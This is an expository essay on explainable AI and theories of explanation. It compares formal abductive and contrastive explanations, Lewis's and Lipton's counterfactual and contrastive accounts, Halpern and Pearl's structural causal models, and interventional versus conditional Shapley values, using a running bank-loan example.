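In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on a laptop, using neural networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 units. On 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, their faster solver usually found an AXp in under a second. The AXps contained 60.5% of the features on average, and for some inputs they contained all of them. For three datasets, the method failed to find the smallest explanations for all the inputs within half an hour. For images of digits with 784 pixels, an AXp took about 53 seconds to find and contained 64% of the pixels on average. The method did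 not find a smallest explanation for any of these images within an hour.

Ignatiev and colleagues also trained four neural networks separately on the voting records of members of the US Congress. For one Republican's record of 16 votes, the networks' AXps contained three to five votes, compared with nine in an earlier explanation of a different kind of model. The researchers called this result impressive and suggested that neural networks may generalize better. But the explanations are of different models, so the comparison does not show that either method of explanation is better. The AXps also differed among the four networks, so none of them can be taken as the reason this record is a Republican's.

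Marques-Silva reports that by 2022 researchers had found polynomial-time methods for computing one AXp for several kinds of model, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, computing formal explanations had proved faster than using heuristic methods. Marques-Silva argues that the guarantee an AXp provides is worth the effort. As an example, Marques-Silva mentions an explanation from a method without that guarantee that was consistent with both refusing and approving a loan, which an AXp cannot be.

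*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) changes what an AXp contains by replacing single values with sets of values. For the applicant the first bank refused, the AXp was an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. An inflated version could be an income of at most 75,000 and savings below 30,000. This version covers many more applicants, and this applicant learns more about the rule from it. The duality between AXps and CXps still holds.

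*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shortens explanations by requiring a set of features to make the output likely enough rather than certain. At the second bank, three of the four possible kinds of applicant with a job get the loan, so if all four are equally common, a job alone makes approval 75% likely. If 75% is enough, the explanation can leave out savings and the guarantor. Like Hempel's statistical explanations, it does not guarantee the output, and it depends on how common each kind of applicant is.

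### Concepts instead of pixels

A list of several hundred pixels is hard to read, even if it comes with a strong guarantee. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds explanations from concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". Its abductive explanations (AXps) are minimal sets of concepts that preserve the model's prediction when all other concepts are erased, and its contrastive explanations (CXps) are minimal sets whose erasure changes the prediction.

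They find the concepts with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. Averaging CLIP's representations of several captions about harbours gives a direction for "harbour". A linear map connects this space to the internal representation of the vision model under study. An algorithm removes the unwanted concepts from that representation before the model completes its prediction.

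Checking every combination of hundreds of concepts would take too long. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. This lets them test a set of concepts by erasing all the others together and running the last part of the model once. The second bank's rule satisfies this assumption, since gaining a job, savings or a guarantor never turns an approval into a rejection. For the vision models, their experiments support the assumption but don't prove it.

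They tested five models on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. They grouped the images by how the model classified them, such as cats it identified correctly or lakes it mistook for pasture. In each of the four groups in their main results, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones did.

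The coverage result is less surprising than it sounds, because they could choose these few explanations from hundreds or thousands of candidates. Two further tests are more convincing. When they split a group of images in half, the most common explanations were largely similar in both halves. When they mixed several groups, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the images, which suggests the explanations were specific to what the model was doing.

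Canizales and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge which concepts were relevant to each group. Most of the models' explanations leaned towards relevant concepts, but many also included irrelevant ones. For ships that CLIP classified correctly, one of the five explanations with the widest coverage combined "boat", "wreck", "sea" and "sausage".

The model itself may not associate ships with sausages. A pixel-based AXp is guaranteed for every possible image, whereas these explanations depend on the list of concepts, the linear maps and the erasure method. Erasing one concept can also disturb others. VGG19, an older network, had the most irrelevant concepts of the models tested, and Canizales and colleagues think the cause may be poor linear maps rather than the network's own reasoning.

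## Lewis on counterfactuals and Lipton on contrasts, 1973 to 1990

Many philosophers once defined causes much like formal XAI defines an AXp. On their "regularity" view, a cause is any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that are together sufficient for the effect, given the laws of nature. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) thought it was time to abandon this view, because such a set can include things that did not cause the effect. For example, a set sufficient for a flagpole's height can include the length of its shadow. A set can also include a backup that would have produced the effect if the real cause had not.

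Lewis preferred another idea from David Hume, that without the cause the effect would never have existed. To use it in his account of causation, he needed an account of statements about what would have happened, which he gave in his book *Counterfactuals*, also published in 1973. His 1986 account of explanation relies on neither the book nor his account of causation. He said that it should apply whatever causation turns out to be, so one can accept it while rejecting his view of causation.

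### Closeness of possible worlds

A counterfactual conditional is a statement of the form "if A had been so, C would have been so". Lewis judged such statements by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The more a world resembles the actual one overall, the closer it is. His rule is:

"If A, then C" is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds without C.

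If A is impossible, the counterfactual is automatically true. If there are closest worlds where A holds, the rule just means that C holds in all of them. But Lewis did not want to assume that there are always closest worlds. For example, if a flagpole is actually 10 metres tall, then for every world where it is taller, there is a closer one where the extra height is half as much.

The claim that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had had 30,000 saved is true because the bank approves in the closest worlds with those savings. In those worlds, the applicant still earns 75,000 and the bank still requires a score of 225,000. The bank refuses in worlds where the applicant has also lost a job or the bank has raised its threshold, but these are further away because they differ from ours in more ways than the change in savings requires.

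Lewis thought we judge closeness much as we judge how alike two people are overall. He gave no formula for it and accepted that such judgements are vague. He gave the laws of nature a lot of weight, but thought a small violation of them, a "small miracle", may be worth allowing if it preserves a large region in which everything matches the actual world. XAI researchers later measured closeness between inputs to a model, which is a much narrower comparison.

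Lewis's judgements of closeness also give causation a direction. The reading on a working barometer depends on the air pressure. Lewis thought it more natural to say that if the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong, not that the pressure would have been higher. A barometer is small and delicate, so a faulty one is a smaller departure from the actual world than different weather. The pressure therefore does not depend on the reading, and neither does a storm that follows. He admitted that other wordings can make the opposite answer sound right, but he needed only one legitimate way of resolving the vagueness to make the dependence run in a single direction.

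### Two stones and one bottle

On Lewis's definition, when two events both happened, the second depends causally on the first if it would not have happened without the first. Causation is not just this dependence, because one event can cause another even if a backup cause would otherwise have produced the same effect.

Suzy throws a stone at a bottle. Billy is about to throw one too, but he puts his down when he sees her throw. Suzy's stone breaks the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would have broken anyway. So the breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, although her throw obviously caused it.

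Lewis therefore held that one event causes another if a chain of events leads from the first to the second, each depending on the one before. The flight of Suzy's stone depends on her throw. The breaking depends on the flight, because if the stone had vanished in mid-air, Billy would already have put his own down. So her throw is a cause after all. Lewis argued, as he did about the barometer, that without the flight Suzy would still have thrown, but her throw would have failed to produce its usual effect. This answers the possible objection that without the flight there would have been no throw, and Billy would then have thrown.

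The chain fails if Billy also throws and his stone arrives a moment after Suzy's, passing through the place where the bottle stood. If Suzy's stone had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle. The breaking therefore does not depend on any stage of the flight, so the definition wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause.

A defender could say that the bottle would have broken slightly later, and that this would have been a different breaking. But on that view, a breeze that slows Suzy's stone a little also causes the breaking, which seems wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about backup causes led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of his theory in 2000. Another answer, from structural causal models, is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone hit nothing. These problems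 did not lead philosophers to abandon the basic idea. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, call counterfactual dependence the "clear favorite" among those who want to explain causation in terms of what happens and the laws that govern it.

A bank can have a backup too. Suppose it runs a credit check on everyone whose score is high enough, and refuses anyone with an unpaid debt, which the applicant has. With 30,000 saved, the applicant would have passed the first stage but failed the credit check, so more savings would not have secured the loan. Yet the low savings helped cause the refusal, because they led to a low score and the bank never ran the credit check. Lewis's chain gives the right result, since it runs from the low savings through the low score to the refusal. So changing a cause of a decision does not always reverse the decision.

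### Explanation as information about causes

In *Causal Explanation* (1986), Lewis argued that we explain an event by giving some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash, whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each has causes of its own. If one person calls the tyre "the cause" and another says it was the drunkenness, they may agree about the history and just be interested in different parts of it.

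For Lewis, explanatory information doesn't have to name a cause. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when a head of state dropped dead, the answer that it was a coincidence rules out a plot. Lewis found some information even in the stock example of an empty explanation, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". It rules out the hypothesis that opium is inert and the merchants secretly give a real sedative to anyone who takes it. By this standard, a bank that says only "our computer refused you" has explained a little, because it has ruled out a clerk's grudge as the reason.

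This makes it very easy to give an explanation but leaves open what makes one good. Lewis listed the usual faults. The information may be false, too thin, already known to the listener, about a part of the history the listener doesn't care about, or more than the listener can take in. He thought the same faults could spoil a description of Melbourne's rail and tram network, so he saw no need for a special theory of good explanation. He also held that a false explanation gains no merit at all from telling people what they hope to hear.

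Lewis agreed with Hempel that a deductive argument can explain an event, provided it gives information about causes. But he rejected Hempel's view that anything short of the full argument is unfinished. Hempel had compared an explanation that omits laws to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replied that the treasure is more like coins from a shipwreck, scattered over the sea floor. Each coin is worth having and is a clue to where the next ones are, and nobody will ever find them all. On this view, the cold night explains the burst radiator even if the speaker omits the law about freezing water.

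### Van Fraassen's contrast classes

Unlike Lewis, who began with the event and its causes, Van Fraassen (1980) began with the why-question that an explanation answers. He argued in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that because an explanation is an answer to a why-question, a theory of explanation must be a theory of why-questions.

Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he ate the apple rather than another fruit. Hunger could explain the first but not the second. Van Fraassen concluded that the question is incomplete until we know its contrast class, the set of alternatives the asker has in mind, including the one that came true. A complete question also has a relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact counts as an answer.

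In the loan example, the contrast class might contain only refusal and approval, in which case the applicant's score is relevant. If it also contains the offer of a smaller loan, a complete answer may have to mention that the bank doesn't make smaller loans.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation. Someone who considered the planets' positions relevant could then get an astrological "explanation" of the refusal. The objection seems logically right to me only if nothing else limits the answers, and a causal theory would limit them.

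### Lipton's Difference Condition

Lipton's 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation* combined causes with contrasts. Under his Difference Condition, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of the case where Q did not happen. For the refused applicant, who earns 75,000 and has 25,000 saved, the explanation depends on which approved applicant is chosen as the foil.

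| Approved applicant's income | Approved applicant's savings | Score | What explains the different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 | Savings |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | Income |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 260,000 | Savings, despite the lower income |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 | Income and savings |

The refusal has the same causes in every row, and only the comparison changes. In the last row, either difference would have been enough for approval, and the condition does not determine whether to cite one or both. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton said that a fuller account would have to address cases with several differences. He also left open how to decide which events correspond. This matters here because "savings of 25,000" distinguishes the applicant from the neighbour with 30,000, but "savings below 50,000" is true of both.

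Lewis had already discussed contrasts, using the question of why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford. He went because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. The invitation was part of the history of the Melbourne trip and would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. His liking for places with good friends does not answer the question, because it would also have been a cause of a trip to Oxford.

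Lipton argued that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton's Difference Condition excludes it because Oxford would have sent a corresponding invitation. Lewis's test compares what happened with what would have happened, whereas Lipton's requires an actual difference.

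The loan example raises the same problem for Lewis's test. The refused applicant and the approved applicant with 100,000 in income both have 25,000 in savings, so the refused applicant's savings should not count as explaining why the bank refused one and approved the other. Yet those savings pass Lewis's test, because one person's savings would not have caused the bank to refuse somebody else.

Lewis could try to avoid this by speaking of invitations in general, but Lipton found that repair too strict. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford too. The repaired test would then reject the Monash invitation even when Monash was the only university to invite him.

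The Difference Condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. If someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is no second thermometer. Likewise, an applicant who asks "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" is asking about only one application.

Lipton suggested that we often use a second case as a substitute for what we really want, which is to compare the case with itself as it would have been. That comparison requires reasoning backwards from a different outcome to a different past. If the bank had approved the application, the applicant might have earned more or saved more, or the threshold might have been lower. A foil narrows these possibilities by fixing everything that the two cases share. With the neighbour as the foil, income and the bank's rule stay the same, so if the bank had approved the application, the applicant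 must have had at least 30,000 saved.

Lewis usually kept the past as it was and allowed a small miracle just before the change. Lipton found it incredible that the laws of nature would have been different if someone had not seen his article. He also pointed out that a trip to Oxford would have involved different letters and tickets, so Lewis's treatment of contrasts requires a different past. This second objection is harder to answer because it uses Lewis's own example. Lewis could perhaps reply that contrastive questions call for another way of settling the vagueness, as he allowed for some remarks about the barometer, but that would bring him close to Lipton's view.

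### Whether contrastive questions reduce to plain ones

Lipton argued that a contrastive question can be easier to answer than a plain one. Suppose he went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. Similarly, someone who knows that the bank favours savers can explain why it approved the neighbour and refused the applicant, without knowing the formula or the threshold.

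Contrasts can also make a question harder to answer. A deductive explanation of the mercury's rise may assume that the glass stays intact, in which case it doesn't explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. Lipton thought the extra work was often worthwhile. A complete deductive explanation of why a car is belching black smoke would include many conditions that the car also needs to run, and removing one of them might just stop the engine. The owner would learn more from an explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

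Some philosophers object that contrastive questions reduce to non-contrastive ones. Dennis Temple proposed in 1988 that "P rather than Q" means "P and not Q", so one explains it by explaining each part separately. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, notes that on this proposal and several similar ones, explaining the contrast includes explaining P. Explaining the contrast could then never be easier than explaining P, but the *Jumpers* example suggests that it sometimes is.

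John Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers tests this reply with a person who keeps stabbing their own hand with a knife and says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. That might explain why they chose the knife over the fire, but it hardly explains why they are using the knife. The example makes Carroll's reply look weak.

Christopher Hitchcock offers a better version of the reduction, which treats "why P rather than Q?" as a request to explain P on the assumption that either P or Q happened. Given that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which one he saw. This also seems to work for two loan applicants. If the bank refused exactly one of them and they have the same income, it must have refused the one with lower savings.

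An objection from the other side is that people can ask why a piece of copper burned green without having another colour in mind. A defender of contrasts can say that the question means "green rather than any other colour", or, if the asker rejects that, "rather than not". David-Hillel Ruben called this last version a tedious way of asking the plain question.

Gijsbers concludes that the dispute is only about words. A full explanation of an event, which nobody ever gives, would cover every contrast, and a contrastive explanation is a part of it. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, likewise describes a view on which the two sides disagree about language rather than about the nature of explanation. Gijsbers sets aside contrasts between events that could both have happened, as when two applicants could both have been refused, so his argument does not directly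 settle the cases that Lipton used against Lewis. Whichever side is right, someone explaining a refusal still needs to know which comparison the applicant has in mind.

### Abnormal conditions

People often ask why something happened without naming a foil, and they still expect one or two causes in reply. Lewis noticed that we single out causes that are abnormal, blameworthy or under human control, but said he had nothing to say about how we do it. *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) offered a psychological theory of this selection, drawing on ordinary language philosophy, which studies how people use everyday words such as "cause".

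In their abnormal conditions focus model, people look for a condition that is abnormal compared with some background case and without which the event would not have happened. A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but oxygen is also present when nothing burns, so people usually cite the spark. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, they would cite the oxygen.

The leading theories at the time, including Harold Kelley's, held that people find causes by noticing what varies with the effect. In Kelley's theory, people explain why someone laughed at a comedian by considering whether others laugh too, whether this person laughs at other comedians, and whether they laugh at this one on other occasions. Hilton and Slugoski treated the same information as a set of contrasts. If hardly anyone else laughs, the person is abnormal, and people cite something about that person as the cause. If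 the person laughs at no other comedian, people cite something about the comedian. Without this information, people rely on what they already know about what is normal.

For the loan, suppose that most applicants earn about 75,000 and have 40,000 saved. The model predicts that people will blame the refusal on low savings. If most applicants instead earn 110,000 and have 25,000 saved, it predicts that people will blame low income. The typical applicant serves as Lipton's foil. But the model predicts only which cause people will pick, and the abnormal cause may not be the one the applicant can most easily change.

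Hilton and Slugoski supported the model with two experiments. Later experiments, reported in *Attribution in conversational context*, also favoured it over Kelley's theory. These experiments also examined how people adapt an explanation to what the listener already knows, but did not confirm a prediction that people who closely monitor how they come across would do this more than others.

Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, added that explanations should follow the ordinary rules of conversation, which require them to be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. Relevance depends on the contrast. If someone asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951, a good answer might be that in 1945 it did not fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies.

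## Structural causal models, from Pearl and Halpern to tests inside neural networks

Lewis gave no formula for how close two possible worlds are, so programmers could not turn his account into a procedure. Judea Pearl's account is easier to program because it starts from equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, trace such equations to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s and call them standard in the social sciences. XAI researchers use these equations to study what a model's inputs cause and what happens inside a network.

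### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model has two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables are background conditions that the model takes as given. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a small example, in which U₁, U₂ and U₃ are exogenous:

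X := U₁
Y := X + U₂
Z := X + Y + U₃

The sign ":=" marks an assignment, as in a programming language, so X and U₂ determine Y. We can solve for X given Y and U₂, but Y does not determine X. Similarly, in a model of the flagpole, the pole's height appears in the equation for the shadow's length, but the shadow's length does not appear in the equation for the height.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes the intervention that sets Y to 3 as do(Y = 3). Y then no longer depends on X or U₂, but Z still depends on Y.

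Suppose that someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and asks what Z would have been if Y had been 3. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes such answers in three steps:

1. Abduction: use the observations to work out the background conditions. Here U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1.
2. Action: replace the equation for Y with Y := 3.
3. Prediction: solve the new equations with the same background conditions. X is still 1, and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

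Like Peirce's abduction, the first step goes from observations to what produced them. Only one set of conditions fits these observations, so no guessing is needed. When several sets fit, the first step assigns each a probability, and the final answer is also a probability.

This counterfactual is about one particular case, unlike two similar-sounding questions about new cases. Suppose the three background variables are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who merely observes Y = 3 in a new case should expect Z to be about 4.5, because a high Y is evidence of a high X, which also raises Z. Someone who instead sets Y to 3 in a new case learns nothing about X, so Z will average 3, though it may be well above or below that in any single case.

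Counterfactual questions are the hardest of the three to answer. Suppose that in a medical trial, half the patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. In one model of these results, 40% of patients recover only if treated, 40% only if untreated, 10% either way and 10% never. In another, 10% recover only if treated, 10% only if untreated, 40% either way and 40% never. Both models fit the trial's results. But for a treated patient who recovered, the first model gives an 80% chance that they would not have recovered without the treatment, and the second gives 20%. A larger trial would not show which model is right, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the general point that two models can have the same graph and behave identically under interventions, yet disagree about counterfactuals.

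A bank faces this problem when it asks whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, but not when it asks how its own decision would have changed, because it can run its model again on an altered application.

### What becomes of closeness

We can describe Pearl's procedure in Lewis's terms. Halpern and Pearl suggest that the closest world where Y = 3 is the one we get by replacing the equation for Y and leaving the others unchanged. Lewis's "small miracle" and Pearl's intervention both break a law locally to make the antecedent true.

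Lewis uses similarity to settle which counterfactuals are true, whereas Pearl starts from the mechanisms that the equations describe and treats similarity as secondary. Pearl illustrates the difference with a well-known objection to Lewis that Kit Fine raised in 1975. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started. But a world where he presses it and someone has disconnected the switch is much more like ours than a world with a nuclear war. On Pearl's account, the intervention changes only whether Nixon presses the button, so the switch stays connected and the war follows.

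Lewis later answered Fine by ranking some kinds of similarity above others, but the ranking is open to dispute. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, argues that such accounts have structural problems with both "the most" and "similar".

*A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* distinguishes two answers to the question of what makes Pearl's equations true. The equations may summarize counterfactuals that are true independently of the model, in which case we still need an account like Lewis's to explain why they are true. Or they may represent causal mechanisms that we accept as basic. Pearl's remarks fit the second answer better. That answer doesn't help someone who doubts the model, but this matters little in much of XAI, because a trained network's equations are stored in a file.

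Lewis and Pearl both usually keep the past as it was, but Lipton objected that contrastive questions often require a different past. Von Kügelgen and colleagues formalize that alternative, called backtracking, by keeping all the equations and changing the background conditions. In their example, Y could have been 3 because U₂ was 2, which gives Z = 3, or because X was 2, which gives Z = 4. Splitting the change between them gives Z = 3.5. Choosing among these answers again requires a measure of closeness, this time between possible background conditions and the actual ones. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not want to replace Pearl's method, and they cite psychological experiments in which people switch between the two ways of reasoning. Backtracking seems better suited to diagnosis, where one asks what must have been different earlier.

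### An actual cause, clause by clause

Billy's late stone was a problem for Lewis because the bottle would have broken even if Suzy's had vanished in mid-air. Halpern and Pearl designed their definition of an "actual cause", meaning a cause of a particular event, for cases like this. It appeared in a journal in 2005 and revised a version from 2001. Slightly simplified, X = x is an actual cause of an event in a given model and context if it meets these conditions:

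- AC1: X = x and the event both actually happened.
- AC2(a): We can hold some other variables at chosen values so that changing X would have prevented the event.
- AC2(b): With X back at its actual value, the event still happens, even if only some of the held variables take their chosen values, and even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
- AC3: X = x is minimal, so no part of it meets the other conditions alone.

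AC2(a) lets us remove a backup cause before testing whether the event depends on X. AC2(b) limits such changes so that they don't make X count as a cause when it isn't one. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions, so dropping a match can count as a cause of a fire but "dropping a match and sneezing" cannot.

For the stone-throwers, Halpern and Pearl use variables for the two throws, the two hits and the shattering:

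Suzy's stone hits := Suzy throws
Billy's stone hits := Billy throws and Suzy's stone does not hit
The bottle shatters := either stone hits

| Condition | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| AC1: Did the throw and the shattering both happen? | Yes | Yes |
| AC2(a): If the other person does not throw, does removing this throw save the bottle? | Yes | Yes |
| AC2(b): With this throw restored, does the bottle always shatter? | Yes | No |
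| AC3: Is the throw minimal? | Yes | Yes |

The answer is "No" because the bottle survives when Billy throws, Suzy does not, and the variable for Billy's hit is set back to its actual value. Billy's stone did not actually hit the bottle, so in this case neither stone hits it. Holding other variables fixed doesn't change the answer, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

If the model had contained only the throws and the shattering, the definition would have counted both throws as causes, because nothing in such a model distinguishes them. Halpern and Pearl call this dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug", since people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model is better. To answer the worry that they might have added the hits to get the result they wanted, they give another model that records only whether anything hits the bottle at each moment, not whose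 stone it is. Suzy's throw is still a cause in that model and Billy's is not, although no chain of dependence of the kind Lewis required connects her throw to the shattering.

Their definition also drops Lewis's assumption that a cause of a cause is always a cause. Suppose a doctor gives Billy medicine on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor gives him none. A second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor not to treat Billy, and this caused Billy to stay alive. But Monday's treatment did not cause him to stay alive, since without it he would have got his single dose on Tuesday and lived.

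The definition has needed repeated revision. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation involves more than structural equations and added a theory of what normally happens. This brings the definition closer to Hilton and Slugoski's view that people cite abnormal conditions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then required that variables be held fixed only at the values they actually had. With Billy's stone held at "does not hit", the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's stone hits whatever he does. The new version makes AC2(b) unnecessary. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and thinks one can show at most that it is useful.

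The two versions give different causes when an applicant has a job, savings and a guarantor, and the bank approves anyone with a job and either of the other two. On the 2005 definition, savings are a cause of the approval, because without the guarantor the approval would have depended on them. On the 2015 definition, savings alone are not a cause, because the applicant still has the guarantor, but savings and the guarantor together are. The causes are then {job} and {savings, guarantor}, which are the contrastive explanations (CXps) of formal XAI. They match because, if a model contains only inputs and an output, and the inputs do not affect each other, the 2015 definition and the definition of a CXp both pick out the minimal sets of features whose change can alter the output.

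Halpern and Pearl also show how to add a foil by requiring in AC2(a) that a particular alternative would have happened. In one of their examples, heavy rain in April delays a forest fire from May to June. The rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but it did not cause the fire itself. Miller later built a fuller contrastive model on the same framework.

### An explanation for someone in particular

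In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to what a listener knows. They represent this knowledge as the set of contexts, or settings of the background variables, that the listener considers possible. For a listener who already knows the causal model, a statement explains an event if it meets four conditions:

- EX1: The event happens in every context that the listener considers possible.
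- EX2: In each of those contexts where the statement is true, it is a sufficient cause of the event, which means an actual cause, possibly with irrelevant additions.
- EX3: The statement is minimal.
- EX4: The listener considers it possible that the statement is true and possible that it is false.

EX4 excludes anything the listener already knows. If someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer and already knows that he worked with asbestos, mentioning his job explains nothing, but they may need to hear how asbestos causes cancer. Someone who knows about asbestos but not about his job needs to hear about the job. A more general version of the definition covers both people by allowing an explanation to include part of the causal model.

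The same applies to the refused loan. The applicant knows their own income and savings but not the bank's rule, so the explanation should contain the rule. A bank employee who knows the rule but has not read the application needs the applicant's income and savings. Hempel would have given both people the same complete argument.

EX2 sets a stricter requirement for explanations than for causes. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a forest, which burns if both matches are dropped or if lightning strikes. Each match is an actual cause of the fire. But the listener considers it possible that only one arsonist dropped a match and lightning burned the forest, and in that context the match was not a cause. So neither match alone explains the fire to this listener, though the two together do.

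People often accept explanations that don't meet every condition. Suppose someone explains Victoria's tan by her holiday in the Canary Islands. It might have been cloudy there and she might have gone to a tanning salon, so the holiday fails EX2. If the chance that it was sunny is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl count the holiday as a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9.

The basic definition requires only that the listener consider an explanation possible, not that it be true. Halpern and Pearl note that a truth condition is easy to add. XAI should add it, for the same reason that Hempel's R4 is worth keeping.

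None of the four kinds of explanation in the original loan example depends on what the listener knows. SHAP gives everyone the same numbers, and an AXp may consist entirely of facts the applicant wrote on the form. Some work on other computer systems does include the listener, such as *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026). It uses a framework in which an explanation, combined with the listener's beliefs and model of the system, must entail what the listener wanted explained. But entailment brings back the flagpole problem, which Halpern and Pearl avoid by requiring a cause.

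### Woodward on what would have been different

The philosopher James Woodward connected interventions to explanation in general in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. On his view, an explanation shows what would have been different if things had been different, by citing a relationship that would continue to hold under at least some interventions. For example, the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow because changing the height would change the shadow. The shadow's length doesn't explain the flagpole's height, because shortening the shadow by moving a lamp would leave the height unchanged.

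As *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* summarizes the approach, A causes B if some possible intervention on A would change B. Intervention is a causal notion, so this account, unlike Lewis's, does not try to define causation in non-causal terms. This matters less to an engineer who can carry out the intervention and look at the result than to someone who wants to know what causation ultimately is.

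Woodward's view also helps to compare XAI methods. An applicant who knows the bank's rule can answer every question about what the decision would have been with different figures. A counterfactual explanation answers one of them, and an AXp shows which changes would have made no difference.

### Two ways to give a feature credit

Researchers who use Shapley values have disagreed over the distinction between observing and intervening. Calculating the values requires knowing what the model would output if only some of the features were known. Lundberg and Lee proposed conditioning, or averaging the output over cases that share the known values. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by drawing the missing features from the whole population, as if the features were independent.

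Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with high savings, outputting 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and ignores whether they have a job. Half the applicants have a job. Everyone with a job has high savings and nobody else does. The average output is 1/2, so for an approved applicant there is 1/2 to divide between the two features. The job's share is

φ(job) = ½ [v(job) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(savings)]

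where v is the expected output when the method knows only the features in brackets. If we condition on the job, we learn that the applicant must have high savings, so v(job) = 1 and

φ(job) = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼

If we instead enter "has a job" into the model and draw savings from the whole population, the output still averages ½, so v(job) = ½ and the job's share is 0.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an abstract example with the same numbers. Janzing and colleagues think it is plainly wrong to credit a feature that the model ignores. In their view, explaining the model's output means asking what its inputs cause, so Pearl's interventions are the right tool. They distinguish a person's real features from the values someone enters into the model. Changing "job" on a form does not change anyone's savings, so explaining the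 model does not require knowing how jobs and savings affect each other in the world. By this reasoning, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is better than the conditional definition it was meant to approximate, and Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from revising it to match that definition more closely.

One objection is that the method runs the model on people who do not exist, such as the applicants in the example with a job and low savings. A model may behave strangely on such cases because its training data contained none, and the attributions will reflect this. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning for this reason in risk management, where unrealistic combinations can make the attributions of closely correlated features implausibly large. Papers often describe the choice using the title of a 2020 paper, *True to the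 Model or True to the Data?*

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree with Janzing and colleagues about using interventions but intervene on the person's real features. If having a job leads people to save, then giving someone a job raises their savings and so changes the model's output. The result therefore depends on how the features affect each other in the world:

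| How the method handles the known features | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on them | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Set them as inputs to the model | 0 | 1/2 |
| Set them in the world, where jobs lead to savings | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Set them in the world, where savings lead to jobs | 0 | 1/2 |
| Set them in the world, where family wealth leads to both | 0 | 1/2 |

Conditioning attributes 1/4 to the job in all three worlds, even where getting a job would not change anyone's savings. When the inputs are set instead, the result does not depend on the world. Heskes and colleagues object that this leaves out indirect causes. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature, which depends on the season. Setting the inputs gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C, although 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

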